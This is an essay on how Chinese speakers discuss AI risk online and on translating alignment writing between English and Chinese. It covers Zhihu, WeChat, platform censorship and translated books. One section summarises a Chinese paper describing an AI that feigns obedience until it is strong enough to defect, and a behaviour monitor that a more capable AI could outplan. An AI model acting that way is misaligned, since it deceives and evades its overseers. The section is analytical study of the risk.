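# Chinese-language online discussion of AI risk, and the translation of AI risk writing into and out of Chinese

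## What a research forum does, and where Chinese speakers write online

Chinese speakers discuss the risks of advanced AI mainly on the question-and-answer site Zhihu (知乎), in articles that WeChat accounts send to their followers, and in a few small groups and organisations. Much of what they discuss was first written in English, as books, essays or forum posts, and a smaller amount of Chinese writing has reached English readers. Zhihu threads on one essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had drawn nearly 280,000 views by May 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026).

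Much of the English-language conceptual work on AI risk first appeared on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people publish original arguments, strangers object, and later authors build on the arguments that hold up. It is harder to tell whether any Chinese-language online space supports research in this way than to tell how many people read about AI risk in Chinese.

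### The basic terms

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm. Someone could misuse an AI system, for instance to help make a weapon, or people could lose control of a system that pursues something its makers never intended.

Alignment (对齐) is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their goals line by line, and a system can score well in training for reasons other than the intended ones. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the AI Alignment Forum's question-and-answer page, acknowledges this disagreement and calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has not yet settled on shared methods.

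Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Many of its members work on AI risk because they think preventing a catastrophe would help very many people. The movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, invites posts from "anyone trying to do good as well as they can".

The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers who gathered around LessWrong, which AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They use "rational" to describe how someone reasons rather than what that person believes, and they consider a way of reasoning more rational if it leads to true beliefs and good decisions more often. They try to state beliefs as probabilities, ask what evidence would change their minds, and admit it when someone has changed them. AI was a topic on LessWrong from the start. The site's lead moderator writes in the guide for new users that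 one of Yudkowsky's ulterior motives was to help people think clearly about AI, at a time when few took the idea of powerful, dangerous AI seriously.

### How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum work

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators read every new user's first post and first comment before it appears. They check whether the writer knows the existing arguments on the topic and responds to them, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard. They put rejected pieces on a public page, without the author's username, so that anyone can check their judgement. LessWrong also limits new users to three comments a day and one post a week, and loosens the comment limit as other users upvote their work.

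Much of the sorting depends on those votes. Each user has a karma score that rises and falls with the votes on their posts and comments, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can upvote a good argument while disagreeing with its conclusion, or downvote a weak argument for a conclusion they accept.

Replies appear in threads under the comment they answer, and each post and comment has a permanent link. Authors can also arrange posts into an ordered series, called a sequence. The founding series, the Sequences, ran to about 700 blog posts by Yudkowsky, and an edited collection published in 2015 kept roughly 400 of them. Regular users expect newcomers to know the main concepts. Yudkowsky estimated in 2014 that only about 15 per cent of the ideas were original, 60 per cent were standard positions, and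 the rest could be found elsewhere with some effort.

The AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is stricter than LessWrong. The two sites share a database and are run by the same team. Around 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the Forum, and between 50 and 100 members could post without review. Everyone else can submit work for review, or post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes the piece to the Forum. The team want the Forum to serve as the field's archive and library, and they treat readers' votes as a kind of peer review.

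Some people dislike the Alignment Forum's closed membership. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, someone replying on the team's behalf explained that the team does not answer applications individually. It looks through them when it next sends out invitations, and it accepts very few people.

A dispute over AI-written text on LessWrong is an example of how people argue on these sites, though it concerned the site's own rules and not alignment. The moderators published a rule on such text and said they might change it in response to feedback. They replaced it in early 2026, conceding that its wording had amounted to a ban and that they had enforced it unevenly on established users. Under the new rule, authors must put any text that an AI system wrote or substantially edited inside a marked block.

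Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected in the comments. He often dictates a draft, has an AI system tidy it and then edits the result, and he listed four of his own widely read posts that the rule seemed to prohibit. The moderators replied that readers need to be able to take a post as its author's testimony, and that a label such as "half written by AI" would not ensure this. They also said that light tidying of dictated text was fine and that their software would not have flagged any of the four posts. Nanda answered that he had not understood this from the rule as written and suggested wording that covered dictation, which the moderators called reasonable. Readers can still follow the whole argument because the page with the old rule links to the new one.

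LessWrong's moderators also posted a draft of their guide for new users and asked for criticism. One reader complained that it didn't explain karma, and users then argued over whether that mattered. The finished guide explains voting in an appendix.

Criticism does not always lead to changes. A reader commented on the Alignment Forum's introductory page that the first series on its reading list had been a confusing place to start, and suggested newer courses. A later comment called the list "even more outdated now", but the page still recommends the same four series.

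### Five tests

These features suggest five tests for whether a site works as a research forum. The tests were devised for the comparison with Chinese spaces, and neither LessWrong nor the Alignment Forum uses them.

1. Open entry: a person without a position or a reputation can publish an original argument.
2. Answers in place: critics can object where the argument appeared, and the author can reply there.
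3. A lasting record: readers can find the argument and the objections years later, and can link to them.
4. Building on earlier work: later posts take up earlier ones, and extend or correct them.
5. Uptake: arguments from the site reach papers, hiring decisions or funding.

Uptake depends on a forum's surroundings as well as on the forum itself. The Alignment Forum's members work at research organisations such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or collaborate with people who do, and some come from funders, so a good post can reach a possible employer directly. In a country with few alignment jobs, even an excellent forum would do poorly on uptake.

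The two English sites do not fully pass every test either. The Alignment Forum alone would have difficulty passing the test for open entry, because newcomers depend on LessWrong to get in. The tests also do not measure readership or truth. A thread with 280,000 views may contain no exchange of arguments, and a small site where forty people correct one another's mistakes could do well on four of the five tests.

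### Zhihu

Zhihu opened in 2011. Any user can ask a question, and others write competing answers beneath it, some as long as essays. Readers vote and comment on each answer. Users can also publish standalone articles and gather them in a column (专栏), which is the closest thing on the site to a LessWrong sequence. Zhihu is far larger than LessWrong. Its *2025 Annual Report* counts 953.9 million pieces of content and 80.3 million contributors since the site began, and puts the share of active users under thirty at about 73 per cent.

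Ranking determines which answers most visitors see. Lu and Song (2022), in *问答社区非建设性回答识别与分类*, a study of unhelpful answers on Zhihu, complained that question-and-answer sites ranked answers mostly by upvotes, so amusing answers and personal stories crowded out those that conveyed knowledge. Zhihu now combines an older ranking algorithm with what it calls a Trustworthy Content Model, which uses AI and users' behaviour to grade content and rank low-quality material lower. That may well help a careful answer about alignment, but writers on Zhihu have to take the grading on trust, unlike those on LessWrong, which publishes its code.

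Timing matters too. In *内外在特征视角下问答社区内容认可度的影响机制研究*, Shan, Shi and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to a hundred prominent Zhihu questions from 2022. Answers won more recognition when the information was good, the source credible and the content distinctive. As the time interval grew, answers won less recognition, and good information and a credible source helped less, while distinctiveness helped more. The interval is probably the gap between question and answer. If so, a sound rebuttal posted months late starts at a disadvantage unless it contains something new.

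Zhihu can also end a debate where it began by closing the question, which keeps the old answers up but blocks new ones. Authors can do the same by restricting comments under their own answers.

The company reports that scholars, engineers, entrepreneurs and developers discuss AI there. Its list of their topics includes large language models, AI agents, robotics, autonomous driving and model optimisation, but not risk or alignment. Because the report is written for investors, it indicates which conversations the company wants to advertise, but it is a poor guide to what people argue about on the site.

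Zhihu has built an AI search tool for its content, and the company says outside AI assistants often cite its answers. But the site has blocked the Wayback Machine, the main public archive of web pages, since September 2022, according to Archive Team's *Zhihu*, a page kept by volunteers who preserve websites. If Zhihu or an author deletes an answer, there may be no independent copy.

### WeChat, Weibo and Bilibili

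A WeChat public account (公众号) is closer to a magazine than to a forum. A person or organisation registers the account, and WeChat delivers its articles to everyone who follows it. The two most important accounts for news of AI risk are AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心). AI Frontiers reports that each has millions of followers and that mainstream sites regularly republish their articles. In that survey, most of the Chinese pieces about Western essays, on WeChat and elsewhere, had between 1,000 and 100,000 views.

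Account owners choose which reader comments appear under their articles and can switch comments off, so an objection appears there only if the owner allows it. A critic who also has an account can reply in a separate article, but the original article's readers may never learn of it. Authors can make only small corrections after publication, so a serious revision also requires a new article.

Every WeChat article has a web address that opens in an ordinary browser. Authors can link freely to other WeChat articles, but they can generally include only one link to a page outside WeChat, at the foot of the text. Outside search engines index only some of the articles, and people mostly find them through WeChat's own search, friends who forward them, or copies on other sites. An article that reaches a very large audience in its first week can be hard to find a year later.

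Weibo (微博) is a microblogging site where short public posts spread quickly and draw many replies. Bilibili (哔哩哔哩) is a video site where viewers' comments scroll across the picture. It carries lectures and explainers as well as entertainment.

### The rules on posting

In mainland China, the laws on posting to these services put much of the responsibility on the platform. Zhihu's *2025 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* lists the laws the company follows, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Provisions on the Governance of the Network Information Content Ecosystem, and separate rules for user accounts and for public accounts. The Cybersecurity Law requires a site to obtain a user's real identity before the user may publish, which in practice usually means a phone number registered to an identity card. Readers may see only a pen name, but the platform can find out who wrote what.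 The law also requires the site to stop and delete any prohibited content it discovers, and to report it.

Platforms have good reason to be cautious. Zhihu warns its investors that failing to contain harmful content could bring "severe regulatory sanctions". In 2018, app stores removed Zhihu for seven days over lax management and illegal content.

Zhihu uses software to check every post before it appears, looking for pornography, violence and "politically sensitive expressions", among other things. Staff then examine what the software rates as high-risk, and the company rescans the whole site at intervals. Volunteers called Public Arbitrators decide by vote whether some disputed answers and comments broke the rules. In 2025 Zhihu dealt with 2.657 million pieces of illegal or non-compliant content and penalised 141,000 accounts in that category. These totals do not separate political content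 from the rest, so we cannot tell from them how much political speech the company removed or how much of it concerned AI.

LessWrong also screens newcomers before publication, but its moderators mostly judge whether a contribution is good enough, and they display what they reject. Zhihu's reviewers enforce the law as well as the site's own rules, and content that fails the first check disappears.

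According to Nathan Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), WeChat, Weibo and the video app Douyin combine software and human reviewers in much the same way. Law also describes an incident from September 2025, after microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and long life. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality, but the message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. The same thing happened to a second user who tried the same phrase. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and an opponent of the Chinese government, and the story relies on two people's reports. It is consistent with what Zhihu openly describes doing to public posts, although this message was private.

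Self-censorship follows fairly directly from these arrangements. A platform that can be penalised for what it misses has reason to remove too much. Writers don't know exactly what is allowed, they know that the platform holds their real identity, and they could lose an account that may have taken years to build. Leaving out a sentence is a small loss by comparison. Law observes that users hold back, or turn to puns, homophones and other coded language that the software does not yet recognise.

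AI risk itself is a permitted subject in mainland China. The four Western essays in the survey by AI Frontiers all appeared to be freely accessible there, and The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet, covered two of them. The politics around the subject is sensitive, above all passages that cast China or its ruling party as a threat. Chinese articles often left these out, and the survey's author thought it more likely that editors and contributors had chosen to do so than that officials had told them to. Editors may have feared a penalty, but they may also have judged that their readers cared more about the technology than about geopolitics, and a reader cannot tell which from the finished article.

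Limits on what people can say do the most damage to a would-be research forum in the replies. Suppose someone thinks a proposal for slowing down AI development fails because of how a particular government would behave. On LessWrong they can name the government and give the evidence, but on Zhihu they may have to drop the objection or hint at it, in which case the proposal's author never gets the chance to answer it properly.

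## Before 2022: early online debate on AI ethics, and the first translated books

People were debating the ethics of AI on WeChat and Zhihu by November 2014, eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) analyses several hundred posts from these debates, written up to the end of 2020.

### What people worried about on WeChat and Zhihu

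Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" through the search engines Sogou and Baidu. Their WeChat search returned 1,173 posts, and 395 remained after they removed duplicates, advertisements, plain news reports and posts without text. On Zhihu they started with 1,123 threads and kept 124 questions with three answers each, for a total of 372 answers.

For each article or answer, they recorded what kind of person wrote it, which foreign sources it cited, and whether the author saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both. They also noted up to three reasons and three recommendations. They tested the scheme on 20 items from each platform and settled their disagreements. They then seem to have coded one platform each, so some of the differences between WeChat and Zhihu could come from the coders rather than the users.

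Researchers wrote 47.1 per cent of the WeChat articles, media outlets and the technology industry about 18 per cent each, and the general public only 6.3 per cent. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65.3 per cent of the posts, people with a stated industry background 16.1 per cent, and academics 14 per cent. Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted anonymous and unverified users as general public, so some of them may have been specialists. Even so, people with no visible credentials were publishing their views on AI on Zhihu, which meets the test for open entry.

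The two groups had different worries:

| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and liability | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| "Concerns for humanity" | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Inequality and the digital divide | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Employment | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy and agency | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems that nobody can explain | 5.6% | 2.3% |

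Loss of control has no category of its own. The closest is "concerns for humanity", which covers fears that AI will surpass and threaten people, but also fears of isolation and of a loss of compassion in hospitals and schools. Some posts on loss of control were probably counted under autonomy instead. That category includes Zhihu posts about a self-conscious AI that could manipulate people, but also concerns that doctors will lose their skills because they rely on AI for diagnosis. Together, the two categories make up just under a fifth of the total on each platform. On WeChat, loss of control almost certainly made up less than that.

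The Zhihu figures are harder to interpret. They add up to only 53.6 per cent, because Mao and Shi-Kupfer used nine categories but discuss only eight. They call employment the second most common concern on Zhihu, yet none of the percentages they give is higher than the one for employment. They also conclude that Zhihu users especially emphasised the future of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 9.1 per cent. Either the ninth category was very large or one of the figures is wrong, so we can't say confidently how much of the Zhihu debate concerned loss of control.

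The search terms may also have lowered the count, because someone who asks on Zhihu whether AI will wipe out humanity has no particular reason to use the word "ethics".

Fears of AI surpassing humans were especially common on Zhihu before 2018, and users often illustrated them with *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. Some users also made their own arguments. In 2019, one used Marxist theory to argue that if AI replaced human labour, people would lose the income they needed to buy what companies produced, so capitalists would insist on limiting AI to a level "not too high or too low". Without capitalists, the user argued, the public could own the machines and wage labour would end.

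An obvious objection is that each company gains by automating further, even if companies as a group lose their customers, so it is unclear who would hold AI back. Mao and Shi-Kupfer coded each answer separately and did not study the comments, so their work does not show whether anyone on Zhihu raised this objection or got a reply.

Only 14.2 per cent of the Zhihu posts recommended doing anything about the risks, compared with 63.5 per cent of the WeChat articles. WeChat authors mostly wanted laws and standards. The most common advice on Zhihu was that people should adapt, for instance by learning some programming. Technical recommendations, the closest to alignment research, made up 17 per cent of those on Zhihu and 11 per cent of those on WeChat. Under a 2015 Zhihu question about why AI should be kind, one user argued that designers should build in ethical considerations, in the order their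 society ranks them.

These critical posts were probably a small part of what people read about AI. In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (2020), Zeng, Chan and Schäfer compared WeChat with People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, using 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018. They found the two similar, though they had expected WeChat to challenge the official view. Industry and political actors dominated the discussion on WeChat. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found more criticism partly because they searched for ethics and left out straightforward news.

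WeChat authors also cited foreign work far more often than Zhihu users did. They most often cited the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, and they frequently cited books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### The first translated books

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that people might be unable to control an AI far more capable than themselves, and that they would have to solve this problem before building one. CITIC Press published a Chinese edition, 《超级智能》, in 2015. In 2018, Zhejiang Education Publishing House published 《生命3.0》, a translation of *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book about possible futures with advanced AI.

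Two more books had Chinese editions by 2022. In *Human Compatible* (《AI新生》), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. The Chinese title means roughly "AI's new life" and omits the idea of compatibility with humans. In *The Precipice* (《危崖》), the philosopher Toby Ord surveys catastrophes that could destroy humanity's long-term future, including ones caused by AI.

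In 2020 a LessWrong user asked why *Human Compatible* did not seem to have a Chinese translation. The user pointed out that China was investing heavily in AI, though perhaps its most influential researchers all read English. One person replied that a local publisher usually buys the rights and hires a translator, and suggested that a promise to buy a thousand copies might persuade a publisher to do so. Another passed on a warning that mass outreach in a new language can create a lasting bad impression, an argument that effective altruists had been discussing since 2018.

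Commenters in the thread also discussed the worry that any AI China built would be shaped by Chinese values. One replied that this assumed China could solve alignment. The commenter argued that an AI its own makers can't control is no more useful to a government than a bridge that might fall down, so everyone gains if alignment research reaches every country. This is a good argument for translating Russell, but it depends on what readers take from him. If they conclude that powerful AI is close but not that it is hard to control, the translation could speed up the AI development it was meant to make safer.

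In an EA Forum post about outreach in China, gpcn wrote that a growing group of people working on China and global priorities had helped support the Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*. The post does not describe this support.

*Human Compatible* also had prominent Chinese backers. On the EA Forum, JakubK (2022), in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, asked whether there was an introductory course on AI alignment in Mandarin. A research analyst at Concordia, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation now called Concordia AI (安远AI), wrote that Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang had both endorsed the book's translation in 2021. Huang, a computer scientist at Peking University, was then director of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Zhang was its chair. Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at a leading Chinese AI conference.

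Endorsements from the heads of one of China's top AI laboratories probably made the subject more respectable, but they are weak evidence of what researchers did next. The same analyst observed that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness (keeping systems reliable under unusual conditions) or interpretability (working out how a system reaches its outputs). Fewer worked on how to specify a system's goals, the subject of Russell's book.

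### The Chinese Alignment Newsletter

Xiaohu Zhu translated the *Alignment Newsletter*, which followed the research more closely than a book could. Rohin Shah founded it in 2018, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Each week it summarised new research on alignment, usually with an opinion on the work, and by May 2022 it had more than 2,600 subscribers.

One issue covered a post by John Wentworth, who argued that as AI systems come to know almost everything, the main limit on what people can do with them will be the interface. People will still need a way to tell the system what they want, even though they and the system may use quite different concepts. Shah's summary was a few sentences long, and the translated newsletter helped people who could not easily read long English posts follow discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

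It is unclear how regularly the Chinese version appeared. In the 2022 EA Forum thread, one participant said that all the translations now seemed to go directly to the English website. Zhu replied that he had "already made Alignment Newsletter sync now". The links may have stopped leading to Chinese text, in which case Zhu was still maintaining the project in 2022 but it had fallen behind. Neither mentioned when the project began, how many issues Zhu had translated or how many people read it.

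The newsletter also carried arguments only from English into Chinese, so a Chinese reader who disagreed with one of Shah's opinions would still have had to write to him in English. Zhu has used English for his own work too. A LessWrong profile under his name describes research on "ontological crises", which arise when an AI's picture of the world changes so much that the terms used to define its goals no longer fit. He writes there that a lack of funding has slowed the work.

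### Chinese authors take up the arguments

Some Chinese academics were themselves writing about the dangers of highly capable AI. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, which Jeff Ding translated into English in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of his newsletter devoted to the essay. Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk") that Chinese academics urgently needed to establish a specialist field. He thought that ethical rules and companies' self-regulation would largely fail to contain future risks.

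At least one direct exchange also took place, between two established professors in the magazine of a professional society, the China Computer Federation. In January 2018 the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua published a two-page piece there on strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's. He wrote that mainstream researchers did not pursue strong AI, and he advised against doing so. Huang Tiejun replied in the next issue, within a month, that people would never be content with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence.

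Three years later Huang returned to the subject with Gao Wen, another senior computer scientist, and five colleagues in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Huang and Gao both sat on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy. The paper, written in Chinese, appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which also funded the project. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as the English term for strong AI.

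Much of their account of the danger comes from *Superintelligence*. They use Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while it is weak and stops obeying once it is strong enough. They also treat control as a principal-agent problem, like that of an employer who cannot fully observe an employee. They argue that because an AGI could adapt its behaviour to its situation, good behaviour in early tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

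They then go through Bostrom's four ways of choosing an AI's motives in advance:

- Direct specification means writing down rules or desired results. Rules quickly run into trouble over words such as "harm", and an AI told to make people smile could do it by stimulating their facial muscles.
- Domesticity means giving the AI limited ambitions, so that it keeps its own activity within set bounds.
- Augmentation means starting with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. The motives may not survive the change.
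- Indirect normativity means specifying a process for working out the right standards, and leaving the AI to carry it out.

The article also draws on other translated or well-known English work. Liu and colleagues borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human abilities as a landscape that computers gradually flood, which Tegmark had retold in *Life 3.0*. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design. They also cite the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and credit it to OpenAI, although most of its authors worked elsewhere.

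Some of the borrowed ideas changed. Liu and colleagues present evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidates at random and keep those that score best, as a feasible way to give an AI human values. Bostrom had thought this one of the less promising methods, because the search can find a design that scores well without doing what its makers intended. Liu and colleagues also tie much of the danger to consciousness, and list "uncontrollability over autonomous consciousness" as one of three sources of risk. In Bostrom's argument, an AI that pursues the wrong goal competently enough would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious.

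Their own additions are mostly about engineering. They expect that research on animal and human brains might make a brain-like computer possible within about twenty years, and they discuss why such a machine would be hard to interpret. They propose separating the network that holds an AI's values from the one that selects its actions. They would attach explicit rules to the action network, because people could not easily control what happens inside the values network. A separate monitoring system, which they compare to an immune system, would watch the AI's behaviour and interrupt any action that conflicted with its intended values. They also call for common standards for models, training and data, and for more trained specialists in China.

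Some of these proposals are hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. A monitor that judges an AI's actions has to recognise a harmful one in time, which is difficult if the AI plans better than the people who built the monitor. Liu and colleagues also recommend research into AI that learns how to learn and develops a human-like consciousness, yet they conclude that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. They do not explain how an AI could do both.

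Still, the article does much more than summarise Bostrom. It selects from his arguments, connects them to its authors' own field and proposes measures that other engineers could criticise. It also says that Chinese researchers and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to making AGI safe. Few people seem to have built on the article in print, however. The journal's page records 5,784 visits and no citations, although such counters often miss citations in other journals.

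Concordia founder Brian Tse and several colleagues later helped translate the article into English. The word 安全 (anquan) covers both "safety", meaning protection against accidents, and "security", meaning protection against deliberate attack. The translators used "security" throughout to avoid guessing which sense the authors intended each time. The English version therefore discusses at length what LessWrong users would call AI safety, but uses a word that suggests hacking and military threats.

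## Whether to translate into Chinese at all: the argument from 2018 on

The warning about mass outreach that someone passed on in the 2020 LessWrong thread about *Human Compatible* came from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. In March 2018 he published *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* on the EA Forum. He thought effective altruists should put off most translation, and wait longest before promoting material in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. He had lived in China for almost a year, spoke basic Chinese and had overseen a full-time researcher's work on the country.

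Todd was writing about effective altruism as a whole and did not discuss AI. But the commenter who quoted him in the 2020 thread *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible?* thought his arguments applied "just as strongly" to the movement's writing on AI safety. The commenter also pointed out that Todd made some allowance for books aimed at a small audience, which could include Russell's.

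### Todd's case for waiting

Todd worried most about lock-in, the lasting effect of a poor first impression. 80,000 Hours had experienced it in English. Many people still thought the charity mainly recommended "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, although its staff had often said this was not usually the best option. Such impressions are hard to undo because web pages and news articles stay online for years and people are slow to change their minds. In a country where the movement had no texts yet, it could still make a good first impression. In China it also risked government censorship.

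Todd thought the existing English texts would be a poor choice for the first translations. *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to the movement, is mostly about charitable giving and global health. By 2018 Todd thought that career choice and policy change often mattered more than donations, and that catastrophic risks and new technologies were more urgent. A Chinese edition would have spread a view that the movement's leaders had already moved away from. Much Western material also recommended charities in Africa, but few Chinese donors gave abroad, and the government had banned foreign nonprofits from raising money in China.

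Todd also doubted that reaching large numbers of people did much good in any language. He thought the ideas were complicated, so short articles tended to distort them, and that a few committed people could achieve more than hundreds who had vaguely heard of the movement. He gave the hypothetical example of someone who puts in ten times the effort and works ten times as effectively, for 100 times the impact. He also cited a survey of the movement in which personal referral was the most common way in and the media had played a fairly small part. One commenter asked whether the media's part was small only because the movement had received so little coverage, in which case the survey couldn't show what more coverage would do.

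Todd's alternative was for Chinese speakers already in the movement to start by talking to friends, friends of friends and a few people with relevant expertise. Once the community had about 100 members, they could start writing texts and testing them on one another. They would publish only after a lot of testing, and then preferably books and podcasts. Todd wanted them to start afresh rather than translate, and suggested imagining what MacAskill would have written if he were Chinese. Such an author might quote Mozi, who in about 400 BC urged concern for all people, rather than the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

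### What the Chinese terms suggest

Todd's best evidence that translation was difficult was the name "effective altruism". People had first translated it as 有效利他主义, which combines 有效 ("effective"), 利他 ("benefiting others") and 主义 ("-ism"). Todd thought that this term for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and that the whole phrase sounded obviously foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. Few English speakers notice the "-ism" in "altruism", but 主义 is a word in its own right, and Chinese readers constantly see it in the names of political doctrines such as 社会主义 (socialism).

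One possible translation of "existential risk" was 生存危机, literally "survival crisis". It differs by one character from 生化危机, "biochemical crisis", the Chinese title of the *Resident Evil* games, in which a virus turns people into zombies. Todd worried that the resemblance would make the term less credible. Another weakness, which he did not mention, is that 危机 usually suggests a crisis that has already arrived. The ordinary word for a risk is 风险.

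Chinese researchers have since used other terms. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey written in Chinese, uses 灭绝风险, "extinction risk", when quoting a 2023 public statement on the dangers of AI. This avoids both the game and the word "crisis", and it is accurate, because the English statement says "extinction". But extinction risk is narrower than existential risk, which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them, so the translation does not settle what to call the broader idea.

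Ji and colleagues use 对齐 for "alignment", an everyday word for lining things up, such as the edges of a block of text. Another Chinese survey, Xiong's *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), adds the word for "value" to make 价值对齐. Xiong starts from two ideas in the English literature: that an AI can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, and that AIs with very different goals may still seek the same means, such as resources. He concludes that developers must combine 智 (intelligence) with 善 (goodness), and says that research on goodness has fallen behind. The pairing makes sense without any English and is close to the kind of adaptation Todd wanted. It may also be slightly misleading, because an AI that does what its developers intend is not necessarily good.

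Terms can also be mistranslated when they return to English. *From "Values Calibration" to "Shared Values Calibration"*, a June 2023 essay from Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, discusses "value calibration" in its English version and cites a Stuart Russell book called *AGI: A New Life*. That title is a literal translation of the Chinese title of *Human Compatible*. An English reader who searched for the book under that title, or looked for the word "alignment" in the essay, would have trouble connecting the essay with the debate it belongs to.

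The word 安全 causes a different confusion because it means both safety and security. Carnegie Endowment (2024) researchers found that it often left unclear which extreme risks Chinese speakers were discussing. In AI, "security" includes content security, as the online magazine Sixth Tone notes, and in China that largely means stopping a system from producing prohibited material. A Chinese reader who sees a headline about AI 安全 research could therefore expect an article about filtering chatbot output, when the author meant research on keeping control of a superintelligent machine.

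A careful translator can deal with most of these problems by adding a short explanation or choosing a different word. Todd argued that few people understood both the ideas and Chinese readers well enough to foresee them. That is a good reason to find such people early, but a weaker reason to postpone translation for years, because translators and readers also learn which terms work by using them.

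### Replies to Todd

In a comment on Todd's post, David Moss objected that most of these arguments concerned mass media, not translation. He said that if *Doing Good Better* was out of date, effective altruists could translate something newer. Todd agreed that he had somewhat combined the two, but said that people who proposed translations generally wanted to share them widely. Moss replied that he knew several leaders of small groups who only wanted texts in their own language to read with their members, and he wasn't sure a group could reach 100 members without such texts. He also argued that Todd's concern for accuracy could favor translation, because a local author who starts from scratch may stray further from the original ideas than a translator would.

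The need for such texts was less clear in China. Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd but thought a carefully chosen set of professionally translated texts could help ideas stick, even within a small group. Wang also gave the counterargument that the first members would very likely be students at elite universities and urban professionals, who could read the originals in English.

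Wang also saw a danger in personal contact. As far as Wang knew, the Chinese government kept a close watch on recruitment by foreign movements. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told Wang that police monitored their activities, limited these to fewer than 20 people and sometimes harassed the missionaries. Wang did not know whether this was still true or whether the police would treat effective altruists the same way. If they did, Todd's quiet approach could be riskier for the people involved than a translated article that anyone can read alone.

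Experience in Europe supported both sides. A commenter who had worked on outreach in Germany and Switzerland strongly agreed with Todd. *Doing Good Better* and Singer's book on effective altruism had come out in German, but much of the more advanced material remained in English. People kept thinking the movement was only about donations, and journalists kept quoting Singer's views on infanticide.

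A Czech organiser said the movement's history in their country suggested that delay might not be worthwhile, but agreed that China was an extremely difficult and unusual case. Todd replied that the Czech group had to some extent followed his advice, because its founders already had contacts in the movement and most members could probably read its English texts. The organiser answered that waiting could also do harm, because volunteers able to build a group have other things they could do and may lose interest if told to spend years making connections first. The organiser added that groups in new countries might develop better versions of the ideas, which could then spread back to the English-speaking core.

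Another commenter suggested testing a faster strategy in Taiwan. This might have shown how Chinese speakers responded to the ideas, but the experiment would have been hard to contain, because mainland readers can read most Taiwanese texts with a little effort or a simple conversion of the characters. A bad first impression in Taiwan could therefore have spread to the mainland.

Todd had softened his position by January 2022. He still defended his arguments as they applied to countries such as China, but he thought the movement was now better placed to expand into new languages and wished he had stressed how important that expansion was. He wanted to build a capable team of native speakers first and then invest heavily in it.

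It is unclear how much translation Todd's post prevented. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *Question about contacting EAs in China* (2023) wrote that his caution had delayed most such efforts "for many years". But the commenter gave no examples and also called him "without doubt the most influential China expert in our community", so the comment may well be sarcastic. Todd's advice did not stop all translation, since people in the movement supported the Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*. gpcn, who reported that support, still thought it wise to avoid broad outreach that oversimplified the ideas, even as others planned more translations.

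### Alignment courses or general introductions

By August 2022 the question had partly changed from whether to translate to what to translate. In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, someone mentioned that translation had been one of the winning entries in a competition for project ideas run by the philanthropic Future Fund. Another participant welcomed this but worried that the proposal covered only general effective-altruist ideas. They thought that translating material on alignment, above all the course AGI Safety Fundamentals, was much more important for reducing the risk from AI.

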